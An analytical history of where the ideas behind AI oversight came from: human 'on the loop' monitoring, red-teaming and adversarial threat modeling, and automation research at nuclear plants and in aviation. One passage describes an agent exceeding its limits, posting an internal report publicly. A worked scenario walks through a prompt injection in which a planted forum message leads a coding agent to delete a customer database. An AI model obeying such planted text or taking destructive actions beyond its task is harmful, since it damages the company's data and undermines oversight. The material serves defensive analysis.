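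The loop terms are still modestly useful. They distinguish a machine that waits for permission from one that does not, which a programmer needs to know when choosing settings for an agent. But the programmer cannot tell from these terms whether the person overseeing the agent will notice anything.

### An older arrangement with a military name

The military and civilian uses are connected mostly by vocabulary. "On the loop" is an odd enough phrase that European and Australian officials are unlikely to have invented it separately, and it was already in use in debates about drones and weapons well before 2019. But they could have picked it up from Human Rights Watch and other critics of autonomous weapons, or from engineers. Showing that they took it from the Air Force would require a citation or a drafter's notes.

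The military used the phrase first, but the idea is older. NASA's reviewer wrote about a human in the loop 44 years before the Air Force plan, and Ferrell and Sheridan had described supervisory control by 1967, in work partly funded by NASA. The Air Force itself presented "man on the loop" as another name for supervisory control.

Civilian examples are also evidence against a military origin for the arrangement. Chemical plants need someone to watch the gauges for reasons unrelated to war, and users of Claude Code moved toward watching as they gained experience. Article 14 avoids the phrase "human on the loop", but it is weaker evidence because the expert group that used the phrase had already influenced European thinking about oversight.

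Human monitoring often works badly, but people have a financial reason to keep relying on it. Watching agents costs less than approving their actions, and one person who watches 20 agents costs less than 20 people who watch one each. The Air Force wanted to save on pilots for much the same reason. People would have this reason without the Air Force's influence, so their continued reliance on monitoring may not come from military funding.

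Military sponsorship therefore probably explains the phrase "on the loop", but not the assumption that a person can supervise from that position. Its most lasting effect may come from what the phrase leaves out. The Air Force planners also wanted trained crews, autonomy that commanders could reduce mid-mission, and trust that a system earned in stages. The phrase applies equally to a user who lets a coding agent run and glances at its log, usually without any of these.

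## Where adversarial threat modeling came from

The idea that a computer must withstand a hostile user entered computer security largely through studies that the US military sponsored from 1967 onward. The phrase "red team" came from war games and reached AI through computer security. Of the three assumptions, this one has the best-documented military origins. But the armed forces also sponsored methods for analyzing accidents, so military funding alone cannot explain why AI companies so often test their models by attacking them.

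### Strangers on a shared computer

ARPA's computing office helped create the security problem that it later asked experts to solve. Under Licklider, it had promoted time-sharing, which put many people's programs and files on one machine. The military had protected computers mainly by locking them in guarded rooms, which did not work when people used them from distant terminals. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates the US military's distinctive concern with computer security from the arrival of time-sharing systems.

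In June 1967 the Pentagon asked ARPA to set up a task force on computer security. Willis Ware of RAND chaired it, and its members included people from the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), IBM, Lockheed and MIT. Their report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), sorted threats into accidental disclosure, deliberate penetration and physical attack.

The task force took accidents seriously. A hardware fault might mix one user's data with another's, for example, or a technician might miswire a circuit that protected files. The task force also considered deliberate penetration, such as a user trying four-digit access codes until one opened a file. A program that tried one code per second could try all 10,000 in less than three hours. A programmer might also leave a hidden entrance, or "trap door", in the software.

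The task force concluded that existing technology could secure a closed system, in which every user had a security clearance and guards protected every terminal, but not an open one, which uncleared people could also use. The members added that the problem had "a civil side", because companies keep secrets too.

The Air Force wanted open systems anyway, partly to save money. It was paying for separate computers for different kinds of work, and for clearing every user to see the most secret file on a machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a ten-member panel the Air Force had hired to plan research on the problem. The panel thought a solution might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified computers by 20 to 40%.

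The panel worried most about the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the operating system, which controls access to everything else. According to Anderson, commercial designers "never considered other than a benign environment". They assumed violations would be accidental and built controls to contain errors. The panel wanted a conclusive demonstration that a malicious user could not gain control, and believed designers could provide one only by planning for it from the start.

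Panel members had some reason to exaggerate, because they were asking the Air Force to fund a large program and several worked for organizations that might carry it out. But they also had good evidence that commercial systems were weak. "Tiger teams", groups assigned to break into computers, had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew about.

Anderson nevertheless doubted that tiger teams were a good way to test security, because their results depended heavily on who was on the team, and fixing the flaws they found did not show that no others remained. If a team failed, one could say only that "the security state of the system is unknown". The Air Force's advisers thus rejected the strict form of the assumption, in which a failed attack is the best evidence of safety. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, made the same point about AI 53 years later, saying that red-teaming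 can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

### Two rules for keeping a secret

The Air Force panel wanted designers to start from a mathematical model of security and build the system to match it. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that worked for the Air Force, produced the best-known model of this kind. According to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, research led by Major Roger Schell, who had managed the Anderson study, produced explicit models of how the government protects documents.

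The Bell–LaPadula model has two compulsory rules, which METU's *Data Protection and Security* states as "no read-up" and "no write-down". Number the levels of secrecy from 0 for Unclassified to 3 for Top Secret, and let *L*(*p*) be the level of a program and *L*(*f*) the level of a file. Then the program may

- read the file only if *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*p*), and
- write to the file only if *L*(*f*) ≥ *L*(*p*).

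The rule against writing down stops a program from leaking data it is allowed to read. Suppose an officer with a Secret clearance (level 2) borrows a program to sort a Secret list of radar sites. Whoever wrote the program has hidden an instruction in it to copy the list into an Unclassified file (level 0), where an accomplice can read it. The program may read the list, because 2 ≤ 2, but it may not write to the Unclassified file, because 0 is less than 2. Without this rule, the list would leak even though nobody had read anything above their clearance.

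Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted step keeps it secure, it can never reach an insecure one. The proof rules out even attacks that nobody has thought of, which no number of tiger teams could do. But it covers only what the model describes, so it does not rule out a spy photographing the screen, which breaks neither rule.

The rules would also protect against accidents. A rule against "writing down" to a less restricted level would have blocked Anthropic's coding agent when it tried to post an internal report on a public site, regardless of why it did so. But the rule would be very restrictive, because an agent that had read an internal file could not publish even a harmless bug fix.

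The model also has a serious gap, because its two compulsory rules protect only secrecy. They let a program write to a file above its own level, so an uncleared clerk could replace the list of radar sites with nonsense without being able to read it. The model also includes ordinary permissions, which might stop the clerk.

### The Pentagon's criteria and the accountants' reply

In 1983 the Defense Department published criteria for evaluating computer security, known as the Orange Book after the color of its cover. The criteria had seven classes, from D for minimal protection to A1 for systems with a formally verified design. Schaefer writes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the book distilled what many researchers considered the soundest proven principles for protecting sensitive information. But the classes applied explicitly to standalone computers, and more and more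 computers were joining networks.

Four years later David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that for most businesses, preventing fraud and error matters more than protecting secrets. A bank that followed the Bell–LaPadula rules perfectly could keep every balance confidential and still let a clerk change one.

Clark and Wilson based their alternative on bookkeeping. They argued that employees should change important data only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent. To move $500 between accounts, for example, a clerk would use a program that subtracts it from one and adds it to the other, and could not edit either balance directly. Companies should also divide sensitive jobs, so that the person who orders goods cannot approve the payment. The same check may then catch both mistaken and dishonest entries.

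This civilian version of security still has an adversary, since fraud is deliberate, but the adversary is an employee with permission to use the system. Honest mistakes matter as much as theft, and bookkeepers were guarding against mistakes and theft centuries before there were computers.

Military officials took Clark and Wilson's argument seriously, and this civilian idea influenced the military's research on the subject. In October 1987 the Defense Department's National Computer Security Center helped sponsor a three-day workshop in response to their paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The other sponsors were two professional societies and a civilian standards agency.

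The Pentagon's detailed approach did not last. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) recounts that the government and computer companies invested heavily in meeting the Orange Book's requirements but eventually largely abandoned both the criteria and the underlying security model. Lipner had served on the Anderson panel, so he was judging work he had helped to start. MacKenzie and Pottinger also conclude that the Bell–LaPadula model lost its dominant place.

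It is hard to know what civilians would have done without the military's example. In a survey of research on protecting information, Jerome Saltzer listed the Air Force and its contractors under mathematical models. He listed a more varied set of institutions, including the University of Cambridge, the University of Toronto and Xerox, under protection mechanisms inside the computer. That suggests wide interest in the problem, but the list also includes MIT's Project MAC, which ARPA funded. Nor does it show whether these institutions worried more about attackers or about careless users.

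### Where the red team got its color

Historians of red-teaming agree that the name is military but disagree about where it started. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, begin with Kriegsspiel, a war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues credit the US military with the term and attribute the color to the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s or earlier.

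These accounts can all be right. The Prussians may have started the custom of using red for the enemy, and Americans may have been the first to use the term "red team". But the Prussian custom may not have influenced the American term, because an American officer in 1960 could easily have connected red with the Soviet Union without it.

The practice of appointing someone to argue the other side is older than the term "red teaming" and did not begin in the military. Gillespie and colleagues cite the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to challenge candidates for sainthood. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add the tiger teams that assessed the reliability of aerospace vehicles, citing a 1964 paper. Reliability mainly means not breaking down, so tiger teams may have looked for accidental failures before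 anyone used the name for people who broke into computers.

Majumdar and colleagues date the NSA's first red teams for classified computer systems to the 1980s and tiger teams for digital security to the 1990s. The second date is too late, because Anderson discussed the limits of tiger teams in 1972. People were therefore testing military computers by attacking them about a decade before the NSA had red teams, so this practice too is older than its current name.

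Civilians also developed this method independently. Singh and colleagues describe how hackers who had broken into computers for fun or profit in the 1980s gradually became paid security testers. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of a hacker group called L0pht to testify on computer security. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook routinely paid outsiders who reported flaws. Some of these people later worked for the government, but many had learned to attack computers without a military sponsor.

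### How red teams reached AI

The clearest link between computer security and AI is a workshop held at the University of Oxford in February 2017, which led to a report published the following year. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) urged AI developers to adopt the best practices of computer security, and listed red-teaming first. Its 26 authors came from universities, nonprofits and companies, and included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive.

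Brundage and colleagues wrote about people who use AI to cause harm on purpose, or who attack AI systems. They distinguished this subject from AI safety, which they described as concerned with unintended harm. Yet they recommended red-teaming to find both "security vulnerabilities and safety issues", extending a method for resisting attackers to problems that might not involve an attacker.

Governments soon extended red-teaming further. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order, since rescinded, that defined AI red-teaming as a search for flaws, including discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to disclose the adversarial testing they have done.

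Red-teaming became widespread in AI a few years after a 2018 recommendation, but the recommendation may not have caused this, since many AI companies already employed security staff who knew the method. Either way, AI developers took it from computer security rather than directly from the army.

### Harms that need no attacker

Some researchers think red-teaming's history now limits what testers look for. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate collections of test prompts. They trace red-teaming from war games to computer security, and argue that it encouraged people to see harm as the work of hostile actors. That view leaves out everyday harms, such as a chatbot that reinforces stereotypes or treats one dialect as inferior.

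They cite a study in which language models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English. This bias can hurt someone without any attacker, for example if an employer pastes an applicant's letter into a chatbot and asks what job would suit the applicant. AdvBench, a widely used set of 500 adversarial prompts, counts an answer as harmful if it violates the model's safety constraints, which a biased job suggestion might not do.

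Singh and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. One practitioner told them, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." That seems too pessimistic, since a tester could play a tired nurse who mistypes a dose, or a teenager who believes everything the chatbot says. But the tester would be imagining a person who needs help, not an attacker, so "attack success rate" would be a strange way to score the result.

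Red teams can also neglect attacks that take more work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviews six exercises, most of them by AI companies. When testers had little time, they tended to return to subjects where they could easily get a harmful answer, and they might not test more complicated risks at all. The companies mostly used broad threat models, such as looking for "harmful" behavior, hoping for more varied attacks.

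Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that AI red-teaming isn't military enough. They say red teams originally questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly use them to test a finished model. A red team of the older kind might ask whether a hospital needs a chatbot at all. In one exercise from the US Army's red-team handbook, participants assume their plan has failed and work out why, which doesn't require an enemy.

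The military version of red-teaming was in some ways broader than the one AI companies use, and the narrowing probably happened in computer security or in AI. Even some security testers dislike the narrower version. One of them told Singh and colleagues, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models." The tester's job was to tell clients they needed a risk assessment.

The critics show what red teams can overlook more convincingly than they explain why companies overlook it. Their evidence comes mostly from interviews and published reports. A company might neglect bias because its testers think like soldiers, or because bias is expensive to measure and successful attacks are easy to count, and the test results would be the same in either case.

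### The case for imagining an enemy

The best reason to test with attacks is that attackers look for rare failures. Suppose one request in a million makes a model reveal a customer's address. If a company tries *n* ordinary requests chosen at random, its chance of seeing the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)*ⁿ*.

For 10,000 requests, that is about 1%. The company would probably conclude that the model is safe. An attacker who found the right request could use it every time, and a red team that deliberately searched for it might find it first.

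Ordinary users would benefit as well. If the model gets 10 million requests a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day even if nobody tries to cause it. But some of the flaws red teams find involve requests so strange that no ordinary user would make them.

An attacker also adapts to defenses, unlike the wind that engineers design a bridge to withstand. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime will rephrase the request after a refusal, so a test with a fixed list of prompts soon goes out of date.

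Brundage and colleagues expected malicious use to grow along with AI, as it had with electricity and computer networks. They also argued that AI developers could borrow from computer security at once instead of spending years building a new discipline. Computer security already had people, tools and practices for dealing with attackers, such as private ways to report a flaw before criminals hear about it.

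### The adversary inside machine learning

Machine learning researchers developed their own idea of an adversary. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and six colleagues at Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook described what they called "adversarial examples". They took an image that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong answer. The change was often too small for a person to see.

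Despite the name, their paper presented this mainly as a puzzle about how neural networks work, without an enemy in mind. Judging by where the researchers worked, companies seem to have paid for a good part of the research. But employers don't give a full picture of funding, since university researchers often have grants from several sponsors.

DARPA became prominent in this research later. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program to develop defenses that would work against many kinds of attack. Until then, researchers had tended to defend against one kind at a time, and the next attack often succeeded. A later program, SABER, is meant to give the military a red team for testing battlefield AI systems.

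In this case the military followed civilian researchers, much as it added deep learning to its grant calls after academics had made it popular. DARPA was also interested in problems other than attackers. Through its Assured Autonomy program, which Brundage and colleagues mention, it looked for ways to show that a system is safe when it keeps learning during use.

Some AI safety researchers now treat the model itself as a possible adversary.

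### Missiles, failed parts and fault trees

Military sponsors had to keep their own equipment from failing as well as worry about enemies, which makes their influence harder to recognize. Engineers usually trace two of the main methods of accident analysis to this work on equipment failure.

In failure mode analysis, engineers list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail, and work out what would happen next. They commonly trace this method to a US military procedure from 1949. To build a fault tree, they instead start with the accident they fear and reason backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bell Laboratories developed fault trees for the Air Force in the early 1960s while studying the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile, whose accidental launch could have been as disastrous as an enemy attack.

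Early work on computer security considered both deliberate attacks and accidental failures. Besides defenses against penetration, Ware's task force wanted research on "failure modes in computer systems" and on predicting how often failures would occur. Anderson's panel also considered accidental leaks serious, but thought well-understood techniques could largely deal with them. That is a good reason for a research plan to focus on malicious users, but it does not mean that accidents matter less.

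AI companies could have borrowed fault trees as easily as red teams. They may not have done so partly because a fault tree needs parts whose failures engineers can describe, and nobody can identify the component of a language model that fails when it gives a biased answer. Red teaming doesn't require this knowledge, since anyone can type a hostile prompt. This explanation is weaker for a coding agent, which depends on many ordinary parts, such as passwords, permissions and backups.

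### A deleted database, analyzed twice

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a slow search page, and the agent deletes the database of all the customers' orders.

An investigator who suspects an attack starts with a threat model. The attacker might be a stranger who wants to damage the company and can post on a public programming forum, but has no password. The company's AI agent reads the forum for advice, finds a planted message telling it to delete the database, and obeys. The investigator would recommend that the agent treat outside text as information and never as orders.

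An investigator who suspects an accident looks for a chain of ordinary failures. The agent might have confused the live database with a test copy that had nearly the same name. The agent also had a password that allowed deletion, although it did not need one to fix a search page. The deletion took effect at once, and the backup was useless. The investigator would recommend clearer names, a more limited password and regular tests of the backup.

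A fault tree can put numbers on this chain. Suppose the agent issues a mistaken deletion command in one task out of 1,000, has a password for the live database in one task out of 10, and the backup fails one time in 20. (All three figures are invented.) If these events are independent, the chance of losing the data for good in any one task is

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200,000.

If the backup is stored on the same server, the deletion may destroy it too. The last factor then becomes 1, and the risk rises to one in 10,000. Fault trees are good at revealing this kind of mistake, because an engineer has to ask whether the failures are independent.

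Multiplying the probabilities no longer works when there is an attacker. The attacker would choose a task for which the agent has the password and have it delete the backup first. Three unlikely events would then happen together because someone arranged them. This is the main technical reason to analyze attacks separately, for both civilian and military systems.

Both investigators would probably want the agent to have a more limited password and no access to the backup. The rest of their advice differs, because a filter for planted messages would not stop an agent from confusing two names, nor would clearer names stop an attacker. A company that always looks for an attacker might find no intruder in its records and close the case without fixing the cause.

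### How far the military explains the adversary

The evidence of contact is better here than for autonomy levels or "on the loop". Three members of Ware's task force, including James Anderson, also served on the Air Force panel two years later. The panel's ideas led to the security models of the 1970s and the Pentagon's criteria of 1983. Brundage and colleagues later explicitly recommended that AI developers borrow practices from computer security, including red-teaming.

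Churches and bookkeepers had planned for dishonest people long before any army had a computer. But the military seems to have been the first to insist that designers of shared computers plan for a malicious user, if Anderson described the commercial designers fairly.

Civilian examples suggest that adversarial threat modeling could have developed without military money. Banks, hackers and the researchers who found adversarial examples all had reasons to imagine someone trying to make a system fail. Without the military's early lead, though, computer security might have looked more like Clark and Wilson's version, which addressed error and fraud together.

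The military had less influence on what lasted. Computer companies gave up most of the Orange Book, which was the most distinctly military part. They kept the general idea of an attacker, but they would have needed it anyway because criminals attack computers. The best candidate for a lasting military influence is the use of red teams to look for harms that have no attacker, because people use the method there even though it fits badly.

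Military funding only partly explains why AI developers rely so heavily on red teams. Military engineers used fault trees as well as red teams, but AI developers mostly adopted the red teams. Military sponsorship probably explains why computer security had an attack-based method for them to borrow. But developers seem to favor it mostly for their own reasons, since a company can run a red team on a finished model within days and report how many attacks succeeded.

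## Oversight research paid for by civilian sponsors

Chemical works, power stations and airlines have no enemy to outpace, so research done for them can show which of the three assumptions arise without a military customer. The researchers relied on people to monitor machines, and some ranked machines by level, but they rarely considered an adversary. The comparison is imperfect because by the 1980s some of the same people were advising both military and civilian sponsors.

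### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why a more reliable machine can be harder to supervise. She wrote mainly about industrial processes such as chemical production, with some examples from cockpits.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The designer's own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in the plant. The operators get whatever tasks nobody could work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that consists mostly of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

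Operators lose the skill to take over from an automatic controller if they don't practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching a reliable controller may be a beginner again, and will have to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

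Operators' knowledge of the plant fades in the same way, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Operators also need to know how the process has been behaving recently. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but nobody has that time in an emergency. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would not have those skills. The same worry applies to coding agents, since many of the programmers who check their work learned by writing code themselves.

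Watching an automated system is no easier, because after about half an hour people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, checking its decisions as it makes them is, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task" for a person.

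Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant's controller fails 50 times a year and the operator, who gets regular practice, mishandles 1% of the failures. That is about one mishandled failure every two years. A better controller fails only once every two years, but the operator is now out of practice and mishandles 20% of the failures, or about one every ten years. The plant is five times safer, but a designer who counted only the controller's failures would have expected it to be a hundred times safer.

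Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator. She thought a plant should shut itself down if that is simple and cheap. Automatic systems should fail obviously, she argued, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, it should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Some failures happen too fast for anyone to respond. If designers could not protect against these reliably and automatically, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

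Bainbridge's ideas about automation have lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reports that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation*, ufried applies her paper to people who monitor AI agents. The post links civilian research to the oversight of agents, but it is weak evidence that the research influenced AI companies. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together. They tend to treat human variability as a problem to control with training, procedures and automation, although few of these measures would work if people did not adapt.

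### Rasmussen's operators at Risø

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen came to human oversight through his group's work on the reliability of reactor instruments, which engineers in the 1960s usually treated as a purely technical problem. He worked at Risø, a Danish laboratory devoted to the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The physicist Niels Bohr established it in 1956, according to DTU's *About Risø*.

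*The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Kant, 2016) describes how Rasmussen added the operator to that problem. A designer cannot foresee every combination of rare faults, or afford spare equipment for all of them, so a plant needs someone who can improvise. But the operator, the human element that Rasmussen and a colleague called "the imp of the system", may also misread an unfamiliar situation and do something nobody could predict.

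Rasmussen drew part of his model from an eighteenth-century French book by Xavier de Maistre. De Maistre was toasting bread with tongs when a burning log fell on them. With his mind elsewhere, he picked up the hot tongs out of habit. Rasmussen similarly divided the operator into a fast subconscious system that handles routine movement and a slower conscious one that deals with new situations.

By 1983 he had sorted operators' behavior into three kinds. Skill-based behavior is automatic, like turning a familiar valve by the right amount. In rule-based behavior, the operator recognizes a situation and follows a procedure that has worked before. In knowledge-based behavior, no procedure fits, so the operator reasons from an understanding of the plant.

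Unlike autonomy levels, these categories describe the person rather than the machine. An operator might use all three within a minute while the plant's automation stays the same. The categories also suggest one reason people approve dangerous commands from a coding agent. By the fiftieth prompt, the user may be pressing a key out of habit when the command calls for careful thought. A designer who saw the problem this way might make the dangerous prompt look different, or require a different response, without changing the agent's level of autonomy.

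Rasmussen's group had much evidence from real work. Vicente (2001), in *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*, lists field studies of electronics repair and of a conventional power plant, and analyses of more than 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries. Governments continued to support such research in the 1980s. The Nordic Liaison Committee for Atomic Energy started a program in which Risø and other Nordic organizations did about 40 person-years of work, funded by the Nordic Council of Ministers and national sources.

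### An override that made things worse

On March 28, 1979, equipment failures started an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether it had closed. The emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators thought the system held too much water and cut the flow back. The reactor was severely damaged.

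The operators were what the military would later call "on the loop." They had all the authority they needed, and they used it to override a safety system that was working correctly.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. The operators' training was poor and their procedures were confusing. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor system had warned that operators elsewhere had made the same mistake and had asked for clear instructions, but none were sent.

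The industry had studied large, sudden accidents most carefully. These happen too fast for people to handle, so engineers had automated the response. Handling slower accidents, which could start with a combination of small faults, depended more on the operators. Bainbridge later criticized this division of labor, which leaves people with the cases that designers have not worked out.

An official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission testified that the prevailing "mindset" treated the operator as "a force for good". Because safety analysts assumed that operators could only improve matters, they could leave them out of their calculations and believe they were being cautious. A civilian industry had therefore adopted a version of the assumption that a person on the loop adds safety.

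Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues examined what the operators could see in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980). They built a full-size model of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through the first 150 minutes of the accident. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. The operators had made 800 changes to the labels. They had spent only 5% of their training time on simulators, though the training met every government standard. Malone and colleagues blamed the errors on the equipment, information, procedures and training rather than on any deficiency in the operators.

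### NASA puts the pilot in command

The same problems arose in airliners, where the automation was more reliable. Wiener and Curry's *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) reviewed the promises and problems of cockpit automation for NASA. Bainbridge cited its examples of people who, when automatic equipment gave them too little feedback, made the same kinds of errors setting it up as they did monitoring it.

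Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, turned such concerns into principles for designers. Automation had contributed to a new kind of accident, although airliners had not become more dangerous as it spread. In Detroit in 1987, a crew skipped a checklist and took off without extending the flaps and slats, which give a wing extra lift at low speed. The warning system that should have alerted them failed, and the crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board. Billings thought pilots had come to rely on such warnings, which designers had meant only as a backup.

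Billings's first principle was that the human operator must be in command. A pilot in command has to be involved in the flight, and therefore needs information about it. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, which has to behave predictably or the pilot will not recognize a fault. Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilot, and each to have information about the other's intended actions. Under this plan the pilot and the automation supervise each other, unlike in a chain of command, but the pilot keeps final authority.

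Billings gave two reasons for keeping a person in charge. The first was that people could handle surprises that the computers of 1991 could not. The second was that US aviation rules make the pilot responsible for the safety of the flight. Better computers weaken the first reason much more than the second.

Billings's report also has a scale, which runs from direct manual control through several forms of shared control and management to fully autonomous operation. Two of its steps closely match the loop terms. In "management by consent", the automation needs the pilot's approval before it starts a new phase of flight. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent until the pilot enabled it. In "management by exception", the automation flies the whole mission unless the pilot objects. Billings preferred consent because it kept pilots involved, but warned that it could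 become perfunctory. He also thought that inventing tasks to keep pilots alert would not work, because they would resent the tasks and find ways around them.

This research served passengers. NASA said the main goal of its aviation safety and automation program was to make the national airspace safer. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* adapts NASA's approach for use in another civilian industry, nuclear power.

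### Britain and Japan had less to say

Civilian sponsors of AI itself can be compared more directly with ARPA, but their programs produced few ideas about human control. In Britain, the main sponsor was the Science Research Council, a civilian body that gave grants to universities such as Edinburgh. It asked James Lighthill to assess the field and published his report in 1973. Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and building robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He thought the results had largely failed to justify the work on robots.

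Lighthill was judging whether the research deserved money, not who should control the machines. British AI research continued on a smaller scale after his report. Large sums returned in 1983 with the Alvey program, which had about £350 million to spend over five years, £200 million of it from the government. One of its main subjects was the interface between people and machines. But the Ministry of Defence was among its sponsors, so civilian sponsors did not provide all the money during the period when Britain spent most on the subject.

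Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992 and spent more than ¥50 billion on it, or roughly $400 million. The project aimed to build computers that solved problems by logical inference, used many processors at once, and could eventually converse with people in ordinary language. DARPA's Strategic Computing program, which was partly a response to it, covered similar technical areas and had a planned budget more than twice as large.

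The Japanese planners thought a good deal about how people would ask a computer questions, and apparently much less about how people would overrule it. They had less need to, because a person can simply ignore a computer's answer. The Pilot's Associate, however, was supposed to act during a flight, so its designers had to decide what it could do without the pilot.

The difference in human supervision between military and civilian projects seems to depend more on what the machine does than on who paid for it. Whoever the sponsor is, a program that flies an aircraft needs more supervision than one that proves theorems. Even the Logic Theorist, which had Air Force money, had no scheme for human supervision. The difference therefore doesn't show that civilian sponsors cared less about control. Individual British or Japanese researchers may have gone further on oversight than their programs' aims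 suggest, particularly in robotics.

### How civilian was the research?

Nuclear power had military roots. The reactor at Three Mile Island was a type the US Navy first developed for submarines. A photo caption in Devanney's *TMI Lessons* describes the four operators as "all Navy vets". A blog caption is weak evidence, but the President's Commission also refers to plant employees with naval reactor experience. Malone and colleagues studied the control room using methods developed for testing military systems.

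Some of the evidence in Bainbridge's paper has a similar background. The half-hour limit on attention that she cites came from Norman Mackworth, whose experiments grew out of the Royal Air Force's wartime concern that radar operators were missing submarines. She also cites a list of levels of human intervention from a book that Rasmussen edited with the American engineer William Rouse after a NATO symposium near Risø.

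Rasmussen sat on a NATO human factors panel from 1981 to 1983, according to the Technical University of Denmark. But he had started working on these problems in 1961, so his approach could not have come from the panel.

The overlap was greatest in the United States. In October 1980 the National Research Council set up a committee on human factors at the request of research offices in the Navy, Air Force and Army. NASA and the National Science Foundation later joined as sponsors. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reported on a workshop that the committee held in Florida in February 1983. Thomas Sheridan, who had helped write the 1978 scale of autonomy, chaired the workshop. The nine experts included Rasmussen, NASA's Renwick Curry and an engineer from Westinghouse, which built nuclear plants. The report was published under a Navy contract.

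The participants discussed power stations, aircraft and military command systems as examples of one problem. They compared supervisory control to managing a staff, in which a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates work out the details and report back in summary. They also pointed out that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, so they may waste time checking a sound system that seems unreliable, or not check a poor one enough because it seems reliable.

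Separating the sponsors' contributions to that discussion is probably impossible. Sheridan reviewed a draft of Billings's report, so NASA's scale is not independent of the Navy's. Billings noted that the question of whether automation should stop a pilot from exceeding an aircraft's limits first came up with fighters. Laboratories also worked for both civilian and military customers. Draper's *Human factors in telemanipulation* describes research funded by the Energy Department at Oak Ridge, where the same group built remotely controlled machines for nuclear plants, space and battlefields.

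In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) trace a single line of research through Sheridan's scale and the work of Rasmussen, Wiener and Curry, and Billings. They add that the Navy funded much of the early testing of automation that adapts to a person's workload.

All this contact makes the similarities between civilian and military work less informative and the differences more informative. If civilian researchers knew the military's way of thinking and still left part of it out, they probably didn't need that part.

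### Which assumptions appear without military money

In every industry covered here that let machines run by themselves, people monitored them. Plant owners had reason to do this without military influence, since their machines mostly worked but occasionally failed. Confidence in monitoring was not particular to the military either. American nuclear officials were very confident in it before 1979, and both Bainbridge and the Pentagon's own advisers later found reasons to doubt it.

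Autonomy levels are a less certain case. James Bright's ranking of factory machines shows that civilians could have invented such levels without military money, but civilians might not have relied on them so much. Billings's scale came after Sheridan's, and Rasmussen, who had the least to do with military sponsors in his early years, classified people's behavior instead.

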